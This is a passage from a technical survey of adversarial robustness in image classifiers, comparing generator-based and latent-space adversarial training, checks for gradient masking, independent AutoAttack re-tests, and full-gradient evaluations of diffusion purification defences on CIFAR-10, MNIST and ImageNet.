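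The classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained with their two-step generator behaves more like a PGD-trained one. Baytaş and Deb quote its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 85.4% on unaltered images, 54.3% under 20-step PGD and 52.1% under 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 61.0%, 31.0% and 29.8%. The 100-step CW attack was slightly less effective than PGD on both datasets, so changing the attack's loss, which defeated the previous classifier, revealed no weakness in this one.

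These results are encouraging, but they all come from attacks that follow the classifier's gradients. Several defences that AutoAttack later broke had reported accuracy above 50% under such attacks. The results also apply to only one version of the method. In the version whose generator received only the image, the classifier had almost no accuracy left under PGD.

Jiang and colleagues also combined their generator with adversarial interpolation, and Baytaş and Deb say the combination raised accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial pictures. This gain is less certain than the others, because adversarial interpolation alone kept little more than half of its published robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The combination's robust accuracy may be overstated too.

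### A wider set of attacks

Dong and colleagues, who train on a distribution of changes instead of one change per picture, tested explicitly for masking. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, they ran six white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, PGD with momentum, PGD on the CW loss, and an attack on the network's internal features. They counted a picture as robust only if all six failed. They also ran transfer attacks and the gradient-free attack SPSA.

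| Training | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 58.30% | 50.03% | 49.40% | 48.26% | 54.37% |
| Distribution, separate search per picture | 86.89% | 60.41% | 52.18% | 51.69% | 50.56% | 56.27% |
| Distribution, explicit generator | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.95% | 51.26% | 50.04% | 55.84% |
| Distribution, implicit generator | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.23% | 49.81% | 55.67% |
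| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 77.40% | 70.85% | 68.81% | 37.40% | – |

When the test went from 20-step PGD to all six attacks, accuracy fell by about 2 points for the two generator versions, much the same as for PGD training, and by 33 points for feature scattering. The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD was 10 to 13 points with a generator and 8 without one, so the gradient at the original picture may be slightly less useful after generator training. Even with a generator, the gap was much smaller than the 28.5 points in Wang and Yu's results.

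Attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients did worse than those that do, as expected without gradient masking. Both generator-trained classifiers kept at least 64% accuracy under every transferred 20-step PGD attack. SPSA reduced their accuracy to 55.8% and 55.7% when it used 2,048 samples to estimate each gradient, compared with about 62.5% when it used 256. The attack was still improving, so a longer search would probably have come closer to the white-box result.

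Dong and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves around 1,000 test pictures, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The average was 1.83 for an undefended network, 0.024 after PGD training, and 0.018 and 0.021 after training with the two generators. The values vary widely between pictures, so the small differences among the defended networks mean little. But all three defended networks have a far smoother loss than the undefended one, and masked gradients of the kind found after single-step training usually come with a sharply curved loss. Dong and colleagues conclude that their method improves robustness without masking.

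This evaluation did not include AutoAttack, but its results for two networks can be compared with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results. For feature scattering, the evaluation's six attacks together left 37.4% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 36.6% on what seems to be the same network. For the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released, the figures are 44.9% and 44.0%. The six attacks therefore came within one percentage point of AutoAttack on both a network with gradient masking and one without it. If the same holds for the generator-trained classifiers, their accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 49%.

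If so, generator-trained classifiers would be robust, and slightly more so than PGD-trained ones. In the main comparison, the advantage over PGD training is 1.8 points for the explicit generator and 1.6 for the implicit one. On CIFAR-100, it is about 2.4 points for both (26.9% and 26.8%, against 24.5% for PGD training). On SVHN, at 4/255, it is 1.6 points for the explicit generator and 0.8 for the implicit one.

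The advantage shrank when Dong and colleagues compared their method with a better-tuned version of PGD training that used early stopping. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the generator versions reached 54.6% and 54.4% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for PGD training. Differences this small could easily come from the random seed. The version that used a separate search instead of a generator reached 55.0%, and it was also the most robust version in the main comparison. So the benefit appears to come from training on a distribution, while the generator reduces the computation needed and slightly lowers robustness.

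### An independent re-test

In every case described so far, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. For their survey, Croce and Hein ran the standard AutoAttack on two generator-trained networks by Jang and colleagues, using the whole test set for each.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.47% | 78.91% |
| Published robust accuracy | 94.61% | 37.40% |
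| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 94.05% | 37.76% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 93.56% | 34.96% |
| FAB | 94.74% | 35.50% |
| Square Attack | 88.00% | 44.33% |
| AutoAttack | 87.99% | 34.95% |

On CIFAR-10, the published robust accuracy was 2.5 points too high. This is an ordinary correction, since the standard PGD-trained network lost 3.0 points in the same survey. The gradient-based attacks give similar results, and the gradient-free Square Attack is 9 points weaker than the best of them, so nothing here suggests gradient masking.

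The network is not very robust. Its accuracy under attack is 35.0%, compared with 44.0% for the standard PGD-trained network and 43.2% for the one that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM from a random start. It is also the smallest of the three, with 20 layers, and is less accurate on unaltered pictures. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the difference is due to the generator and how much to the network's size.

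On MNIST, by contrast, the gradient-based attacks gave roughly the published accuracy, but Square Attack then lowered it by more than 5 points. Across the 10,000 test images, the three gradient-based attacks together added only about one error to those Square Attack had found. The gap between Square Attack and the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack is 5.6 points, the widest among the nine MNIST networks in the survey, compared with 2 points for the PGD-trained network.

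Part of the 5.6-point gap comes from the choice of attack. An untargeted version of the DLR attack with five restarts, which AutoAttack does not include, cut accuracy to 92.2% and would narrow the gap to about 4 points. Even so, gradient-based attacks failed to find adversarial examples that exist for at least 4% of the pictures. This is a mild case of gradient masking by the definition used here.

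Gradient masking made the generator-trained network look more robust than the PGD-trained one. The published robust accuracies were 94.6% and 89.6%, but under AutoAttack they fell to 88.0% and 88.5%. The generator-trained network was still highly robust for MNIST, though no longer an improvement over PGD training.

### Masking and robustness, method by method

In the table below, a result is sound if accuracies under several kinds of attack, at least one of them gradient-free, differ by no more than the few points that are normal for PGD training. A result is inflated if a stronger attack lowered accuracy by much more than that. In the results described above, the remaining methods were tested only with gradient and transfer attacks, which did not outright contradict their reported accuracies. All the accuracies are upper limits, and they can't be used to rank the methods because the networks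 and budgets differ.

| Method | Attacks | Verdict on the measurement | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One gradient step, direct and transferred | Not adequately tested | Unknown under multi-step attack |
| Wang and Yu | FGSM, ten-step PGD, transfer, fresh generators | Not adequately tested; masking under FGSM on SVHN | CIFAR-10: 44.3% (small network) and 49.6% (wide); above PGD training on the small network, well below it on the wide one |
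| Jiang and colleagues, two-step generator | PGD and CW, up to 100 steps | Not adequately tested | CIFAR-10: 52.1% under PGD, close to good PGD training |
| Jang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Tested and sound | 35.0%, low, on a small network |
| Jang and colleagues, MNIST | AutoAttack | Tested and inflated, from 88.0% to 94.6% | 88.0%, level with PGD training |
| Dong and colleagues, both generators | Six white-box attacks, transfer, SPSA, fresh generators | Tested and sound | CIFAR-10: 50.0% and 49.8%, up to 2 points above PGD training |
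| Baytaş and Deb | PGD and CW up to 100 steps, transfer, AdvGAN | Tested and inflated | CIFAR-10: 48.6% under PGD and 27.5% under CW, against 45.3% and 46.5% for PGD training |

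## Does training on examples from a generator's latent space protect against pixel attacks?

The generators described so far change a given picture by at most ε per pixel. In other work, a "generated adversarial example" is a whole picture drawn by a generative model and chosen because the classifier gets it wrong. The generative model decodes a latent code, a short list of numbers, into a picture, and the attacker searches over codes instead of pixels:

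$$\text{pixel attack: }\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \text{latent attack: }\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta}L\big(\theta,g(z+\zeta),y\big)$$

Here g is the generative model, z is a latent code for a picture of class y, and ζ is a change to the code, with no entry larger than η. The pixel budget does not apply to a latent attack, because a small ζ can thicken a pen stroke or turn a face, which changes many pixels by far more than ε. A small pixel budget keeps the original label correct, so a latent attack needs another way to ensure this.

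Searching over codes still uses the classifier's gradients, which pass back through g to the code, so masked gradients can misdirect this search just as they can misdirect a generator's training.

### Pictures made from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic picture that people and the classifier label differently. It need not resemble any existing picture. They trained a GAN that takes a label y as well as a random code z⁰, then looked for a nearby code z that minimizes

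$$-\log p_t\big(g(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\kappa,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c_y\big(g(z,y)\big)$$

The first term raises p_t, the probability that the attacked classifier gives to a wrong label t. The second penalizes any of the m numbers in the code that moves more than κ from its starting value. The third uses c_y, the probability that a separate classifier, trained with the GAN, gives to the intended label. Five people then labelled each picture, and the attack counted as a success only if the majority chose the intended label.

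By this measure, the latent-space attack succeeded 85.2% of the time against a PGD-trained MNIST network, while the best published pixel attack fooled that network on 10.4% of pictures. The two figures measure different things, because the latent search produces pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so its success rate mainly shows how often people still saw the intended digit.

Gradient masking can't explain results like these. Song and colleagues also attacked an MNIST classifier that had been mathematically proven to limit any pixel attack with a budget of 0.1 to success on at most 5.8% of digits. The proof covers every permitted change, including any that gradient attacks would miss. The latent attack still succeeded 88.8% of the time, because it made a kind of change that neither the defence nor the proof covers.

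In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and Hopcroft (2019) avoided searching for each picture by retraining the generative model. They adjusted the weights of a copy of a trained model until the classifier mislabelled its pictures, penalising departures from the original model's output. The retrained model made 1,000 adversarial pictures in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took more than 15 minutes. Against one PGD-trained MNIST network, it succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for PGD. But Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the classifier's label differed from the one given to the generative model, so some of these pictures may have looked like another digit to people too.

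### Training on pictures that stay realistic

Realistic pictures occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. This part is often called the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied whether adversarial examples stay on it in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They built a dataset by using a known formula to shift, shear, scale and rotate letters in 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifold with a separate generative model for each class.

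Ordinary pixel attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle. For the letters, the picture on the manifold closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original test picture. Stutz and colleagues argue that if training has made the loss nearly constant among realistic pictures, its gradient has almost no component along the manifold. A gradient attack then has to leave the manifold to raise the loss.

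An attack in the generator's latent space produces examples that lie on the data manifold, or close to it if the generator is only approximate. Training on these examples reduced test error on unaltered images, most clearly for letters when there was little training data. The benefit was smaller for handwriting and nearly disappeared for clothing, where the generator was less accurate.

Better accuracy on unaltered images did not make networks robust to pixel attacks. At ε = 0.3, the success rate of a 40-step pixel attack barely depended on test error, except in networks trained on pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially ordinary generalization.

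The experiments were not designed to test for gradient masking, but they were repeated with transferred examples. These succeeded much less often than white-box attacks, in some cases 10% of the time or less compared with 80% or more. White-box attacks are expected to succeed more often than transferred examples when gradients are useful to the attacker.

### Training on pixel and latent attacks together

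In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of training on more complex pictures. They trained StyleGAN, a model that can generate detailed photographs, on pictures from ten broad ImageNet classes. They found a latent code for each picture and replaced the picture with its decoded version. This gave them 69,480 training pictures and 7,200 test pictures that the model could reproduce exactly.

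They trained 50-layer networks on pixel attacks with a budget of 4/255, on latent attacks with η = 0.02, or on both. The combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\Big\{\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(\theta,g(w_i)+\delta,y_i\big)+\max_{\lVert\lambda\rVert_\infty\le\eta}L\big(\theta,g(w_i+\lambda),y_i\big)\Big\}$$

Here wᵢ is the latent code of picture i, and λ is the change to it. Each search took five gradient steps during training and 50 in the tests.

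| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel FGSM | Pixel PGD | Worst of three pixel attacks | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 7.2% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.8% | 17.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 20.2% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.1% | 21.7% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 49.1% | 37.9% | 36.7% | 20.5% |

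Latent training gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. PGD found adversarial examples for nearly every picture, so gradient masking did not inflate the robustness measured with PGD. FGSM, however, missed many of these examples. After five-step latent training, accuracy was 21 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, compared with less than 3 points after ordinary training. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness.

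Training on both attacks kept most of the protection from each. Compared with pixel training, it lowered accuracy by 1 point under PGD and by about 2 points under the worst of the three pixel attacks, but raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost 5 points. Lin and colleagues also report gains of about 10% against artificial fog and against changes limited by Euclidean distance, neither of which they used in training.

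The evidence against masking is weaker for the combined method. All three pixel attacks (FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum) follow gradients of the same loss. The latent accuracies come from one gradient attack, so a gradient-free search over latent codes would be a useful check.

### Why each kind of training protects different directions

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness in Directions of the Data Manifold* gives a theoretical account of this pattern. It assumes that the data come from a mixture of Gaussians, each with more spread in some directions than in others. Under this assumption, pixel attacks mainly exploit directions in which the data vary little, and latent attacks mainly exploit directions in which the data vary a lot. Training on either kind of attack protects the model in the directions which that attack exploits.

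A simplified case shows why. Suppose each input has two features, A and B. In one class, A averages 1 and B averages 0.01, and in the other they average −1 and −0.01. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for A and 0.01 for B. They are equally informative, since each average is one standard deviation from zero.

The generative model multiplies each latent number by the feature's standard deviation and adds the class average. A latent budget of 0.5 can therefore move A by 0.5 but B by only 0.005. A pixel budget of 0.1 can move either feature by 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for A but ten standard deviations for B.

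| Classifier uses the sign of | Unaltered inputs | Pixel attack, budget 0.1 | Latent attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + 100B | 92% | 0% | 76% |
| A | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Among all classifiers that use the sign of a weighted sum, A + 100B is the most accurate under this latent attack, and A alone is the most accurate under this pixel attack. Latent training would therefore keep the large weight on B, which lets pixel attacks defeat the classifier. Pixel training would drop B and lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. Neither classifier masks its gradients, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same at every input and gives the direction of the most damaging change.

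If B did not vary within a class, no latent code could change it, however large the latent budget. This matches the finding by Stutz and colleagues that pixel attacks leave the manifold. Real images do not follow a Gaussian mixture, and deep networks are not weighted sums, so the theory only gives a reason to expect what Lin and colleagues measured.

### LADDER

Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, use the classifier's own features as the latent code. They take the numbers that enter its last layer and fit a linear boundary between two classes. They then move a picture's features along the perpendicular to that boundary, and a generator decodes the result:

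$$\hat{x}=G(z+\kappa\,\beta\,d)$$

Here z is the list of features, d is the perpendicular, β weights the features by importance, and κ sets the size of the move. Zhou and colleagues retrain the classifier on these pictures and the originals. The new pictures keep their original labels, although Zhou and colleagues note that some of those near the boundary are ambiguous even to people.

They also trained classifiers on other kinds of adversarial examples. The table shows their MNIST results, with a pixel budget of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. They left out attacks that the classifier had trained on, which are marked with dashes.

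| Training examples | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD | LADDER's latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.7% | 69.8% |
| FGSM | – | 76.3% | 66.8% |
| PGD | 81.0% | – | 67.7% |
| Latent search by Song and colleagues | 28.7% | 17.1% | 72.6% |
| LADDER | 19.6% | 9.0% | 98.2% |

LADDER protected the classifier well against its own latent attack but very little against PGD. Training on pixel attacks protected it well against PGD but slightly lowered its accuracy under the latent attack. Zhou and colleagues average each method's rank over several attacks, so LADDER comes first in their white-box comparison even though PGD fooled the LADDER-trained classifier on 91% of pictures.

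On MNIST, comparing white-box and transfer attacks shows no sign of gradient masking in LADDER's classifier. Its accuracy was 9.0% under white-box PGD and 49.2% on PGD examples made with another network, so its gradients were useful to an attacker. The low accuracy reflects training examples that did not cover pixel attacks.

Zhou and colleagues also report 99.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on MNIST, but they generated the adversarial examples without access to the trained classifier. An undefended classifier scored 99.6% on the same test, so the examples hardly transferred and the result isn't evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, LADDER scored 47.8% against transferred AutoAttack examples, compared with 42.3% for the undefended classifier and 69.4% for the PGD-trained one. Training on pixel changes therefore worked much better even against transfer attacks, which LADDER was meant to resist.

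A poor generative model can make latent training harmful. Zhou and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on examples from Song and colleagues' search. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 48.7%, compared with 89.0% without adversarial training. Transferred PGD examples reduced its accuracy to 11.0%, about the level of random guessing.

### Changing style and fine detail

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, change two sets of variables inside StyleGAN. Style variables control broad features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise variables control fine detail. The style variables s follow an update much like PGD's:

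$$s^{t+1}=s^t-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\nabla_{s}\,L\big(\theta,\,g(s^t,n^t),\,y_{\text{least}}\big)\Big)$$

The variable n denotes the noise variables, which have a similar update, and y_least is the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. For LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, the step size was 0.004 for style and 0.2 for noise. The search stopped once the classifier mislabeled the picture, usually after 2 to 10 steps. The pixels could change by any amount. The classifier trained on equal numbers of unaltered and adversarial pictures.

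Poursaeed and colleagues report that the resulting classifiers resist recolouring, spatial distortion, perceptual changes and additive pixel changes better than earlier defences, even though the classifiers were not trained on any of these changes. Robustness to additive changes would be surprising, because Lin and colleagues' latent-trained networks had almost no accuracy left under PGD. The noise variables may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues changed only the style code, while changes to the noise variables alter fine detail and may reach some of the low-variance directions that pixel attacks exploit.

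Gradient masking is another possible explanation. Testing several kinds of change shows how many of them a defence covers, but not whether each attack found the adversarial examples that exist. To distinguish between the two explanations, a tester would need to run many-step white-box PGD with more than one loss, then a gradient-free attack, all at a stated pixel budget.

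## Can a generator help gradient-based training instead of replacing it?

A generator can also work alongside the gradient search by choosing where the search starts, supplying more images to attack, or cleaning each image before classification.

### A learned starting point for FGSM

FGSM with a random start draws its noise without regard to the picture. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, train a small generator to choose a starting point for each picture instead:

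$$s=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),\qquad \eta=\varepsilon\,g_\phi(x,s),\qquad \delta=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big)$$

Here s holds the signs of the gradient at the original picture. The generator g_φ has three layers and outputs values between −1 and 1, so the starting change η is always within the budget. The program then takes an FGSM step of size α from x + η to get x + δ. The classifier trains to lower the loss on x + δ, and the generator trains to raise it.

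The sign function in the last step is flat almost everywhere, so no gradient reaches the generator through it. The generator learns only through η, at pixels where the projection Π does not clip the result. The generator also needs few updates. Jia and colleagues tried updating it once every 1 to 40 classifier updates and were surprised to get the most robust classifier at an interval of 20. Wang and Yu, whose generator produced the whole perturbation, took five generator steps for every classifier step. An out-of-date generator probably does less harm in Jia and colleagues' method because a fresh gradient step always follows its output.

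Each classifier update needs three pairs of forward and backward passes, the same number as two-step PGD training, plus the generator's own passes. The table shows results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 110 epochs.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 83.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51 min |
| GradAlign | 84.4% | 46.1% | 42.6% | 178 min |
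| PGD, two steps | 86.6% | 46.5% | 44.1% | 77 min |
| PGD, four steps | 86.6% | 46.9% | 44.6% | 119 min |
| FGSM, learned start | 85.3% | 51.8% | 47.9% | 83 min |
| PGD, ten steps | 82.7% | 52.3% | 48.9% | 265 min |

Training ended in catastrophic overfitting with the random start but not with the learned start. The learned-start network's accuracy was 3.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.3 points lower for the network trained on ten-step PGD, so the learned start shows no more sign of masking than multi-step training. Training with the learned start came within a point of the accuracy of ten-step training in less than a third of the time. On a wider network, the learned start reached 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 51.7% for ten-step training.

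On CIFAR-100, the learned start reached 30.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 28.9% for ten-step training, but 25.2% compared with 25.5% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore overstated the learned start's robustness slightly more than that of ten-step training. On ImageNet at 8/255, the learned start kept 21.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while the random start again fell to zero. Jia and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on ImageNet.

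The generator helps because it strengthens the inner maximization. During training, its examples fooled the current classifier more often than two-step PGD examples did, though less often than ten-step ones. But much of the benefit seems to come from the gradient signs. A generator that received only the signs prevented the collapse and reached 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the generator received only the picture, the collapse still occurred, and accuracy ended at 7.6% under 50-step PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues had found the same weakness in generators without gradient information, but here it appeared even though an FGSM step followed the generator's output.

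However, a learned start may not be necessary. N-FGSM needs less computation and scored almost the same under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark (47.8%). Although the training schedules differ, the similar scores leave little for a generator to add at this budget. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also chose a random start with a suitable step size over a learned one, because it gave comparable robustness with less computation. Jia and colleagues tested no budget above 8/255, so their results don't cover the larger budgets at which N-FGSM falls behind.

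### Synthetic training images

Adversarial training usually works better on the training pictures than on new ones. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, measured the length of the loss gradient while a network trained on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. It settled at a low level around the training pictures but kept growing around the test pictures. They proposed training on PGD examples made from a GAN's pictures as well as from real ones:

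$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\tilde x+\delta,\tilde y)\Big]$$

Here x̃ is a synthetic image with label ỹ, and λ sets the weight of the synthetic images. In Rob-GAN, the discriminator is also the classifier. It first trains alongside the generator, while PGD perturbs the real images, and then trains on this objective alone.

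When PGD could change each pixel by at most about 5 brightness levels, Rob-GAN raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.7% to 57.4%. Under a stronger attack, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 36.4%. Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD and expected other gradient-based attacks to give the same results, but that would not rule out gradient masking.

Later work used better generative models and far more images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models only on the original training set, then added the generated images to it. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 66.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 9 points above the previous best without outside data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which produces images by starting from noise and removing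 it in small steps. Their networks reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) then studied how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic pictures. Their best network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

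All of these methods still use a gradient search. The generative model supplies a picture and sometimes its label, and a multi-step attack on the current classifier then computes the adversarial change. A classifier could learn to mislead a weak attack on synthetic pictures as it can on real ones, so adding generated pictures doesn't remove the degenerate minimum.

Generated pictures improve robustness by covering more of the space of pictures. Extra real photographs had already helped in the same way, and Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic pictures drawn from a simple random distribution helped somewhat. Masking probably doesn't explain the high scores, because they were measured with AutoAttack and the training is multi-step, a kind that had already passed such tests.

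### Cleaning pictures before classification

A generative model can also clean each picture at test time, as PixelDefend does, before an ordinary classifier f labels it. Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) looks for the GAN output closest to the picture:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2,\qquad\text{label}=f\big(G(z^*)\big)$$

Defense-GAN cleans an input x by replacing it with G(z*), the closest image to x that it can find among its GAN's outputs. This is meant to remove the adversarial change, on the idea that the GAN can generate only natural images. Finding z* takes a long gradient descent, and an attacker who wants the gradient with respect to x must differentiate through all of it. Of the defences with obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues attacked, Defense-GAN was the only one they did not break completely. By approximating the cleaning step, they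 fooled it on 45% of MNIST digits.

They also found adversarial examples among the GAN's own outputs. A perfect search would return these pictures unchanged, so the defence would fail against them. The actual search was too imprecise to preserve them, which made the defence harder to attack.

Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model for the cleaning. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to drown out the adversarial change and then removes the noise in many small steps:

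$$x_T=\sqrt a\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,r,\qquad x_{t-1}=D(x_t,r_t)\quad\text{for }t=T,\dots,1$$

Here r and rₜ are random noise, a sets how much of the original picture survives, and D is one denoising step. The classifier labels the final picture, x₀. By the chain rule, the gradient that a white-box attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L=\sqrt a\;J_T^{\top}J_{T-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_0}L$$

where Jₜ holds the derivatives of xₜ₋₁ with respect to xₜ. Standard software stores the full computation for every step until it has worked out this product, which can exceed a graphics card's memory. Early tests therefore used shortcuts.

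DiffPure's designers used an adjoint method, which estimates the gradient with little memory. They reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Another shortcut, BPDA, substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did for thermometer encoding. For purifiers, attackers usually treat the output as equal to the input, which replaces the product of J's with the identity matrix.

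*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows why replacing the cleaning step with the identity when computing gradients works for some cleaning methods and not others. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean picture, so the identity is a fair approximation. Diffusion models change even clean pictures substantially, so the approximate gradient is very different from the real one.

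### Re-tests with full gradients

In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the whole product by gradient checkpointing. The program saves only the picture and the noise at each step. On the way back, it recomputes one step at a time, finds that step's derivatives and discards them. Memory use on the graphics card stays constant, and the running time roughly doubles. Their gradients matched the exact ones to within about one part in a million.

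They also tested purification with an energy-based model, which assigns a score to every picture. It cleans a picture by moving it toward better-scoring ones over 1,500 steps, with some added noise. On their hardware, ordinary differentiation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

The table gives accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. All attacks averaged gradients over 20 random runs of the cleaning process.

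| Cleaning method | No attack | Identity shortcut | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 42.8% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 92.9% | 76.5% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | 85.7% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

The identity shortcut made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was. The test used only 510 pictures, so each score has a sampling error of up to about 4 points either way, but that is far too small to explain the differences. Du and colleagues retrained the energy-based model in the table with smoother internal functions. The published version scored 54.9% in its designers' test, which also used a shortcut. The full-gradient result does not strictly apply to that version.

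On 100 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks using full gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% originally reported.

Under the definition used here, these defences do not fully mask their gradients, because the correct gradients lead to adversarial examples. But the early testers did not have the correct gradients, so the effect on measured robustness was the same as if the gradients had been masked. More PGD steps would not have fixed this.

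Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier checkpointing implementations that they examined. In some, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others averaged too few random runs, which made the gradients noisy. Some purifiers use the original picture to guide the denoising, and the earlier code left out the part of the gradient that passes through this guidance. This matters most for recent defences that start from pure noise, because the guidance is then the only path from the input to the output.

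Kassis and colleagues also argue that an attack with correct gradients mainly targets the purifier, steering it to produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The purifier is a diffusion model, which is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. They therefore dispute the claim by purification's supporters that the diffusion model returns pictures to the natural range, so an attack can only try to evade it.

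### How randomness affects the score

Purification gives a different result each time, so an adversarial picture may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the classifier mislabels a picture after 10% of purifications. A test with one purification would record an error 10% of the time. A test that averages the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications would usually record no error. A test that allows the attacker ten tries and counts any error would record an error 65% of the time.

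This helps explain why published results disagree. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues saved the adversarial images its code produced and tested each one on 50 new purifications, accuracy was 61.6%. They warn that stopping at the first random failure can make an attack look stronger than it is. Weak gradients cause the opposite error, overstating robustness.

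Kassis and colleagues report a worst-case robustness below 17.19%, counting the attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to an error. This measure suits a spam filter, where the sender can resubmit a message many times, but the figure isn't comparable with the 42.8% that Du and colleagues measured from averaged outputs. Kassis and colleagues also brought accuracy close to 0% with smooth changes spread over many pixels. They present this as an alternative to attacks with a conventional budget, so the result is weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

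*ADBM* (2024) had also judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and attacked it using full gradients. The attack grew no stronger with more steps or more averaging, which is some evidence that the search had converged. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another purification method, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses it, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training. The work it cites found PGD with averaged gradients more effective than AutoAttack, so AMRM-Pure's robustness scores may be somewhat high.

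Diffusion models have contributed more to robustness as a source of training pictures than as purifiers. Du and colleagues reported 42.8% robust accuracy for a 28-layer classifier with DiffPure in front of it. Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 67.3% under AutoAttack with a classifier of the same design, trained on PGD-style attacks against synthetic pictures. This classifier also labels a new picture in only one pass.

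### ATGAN

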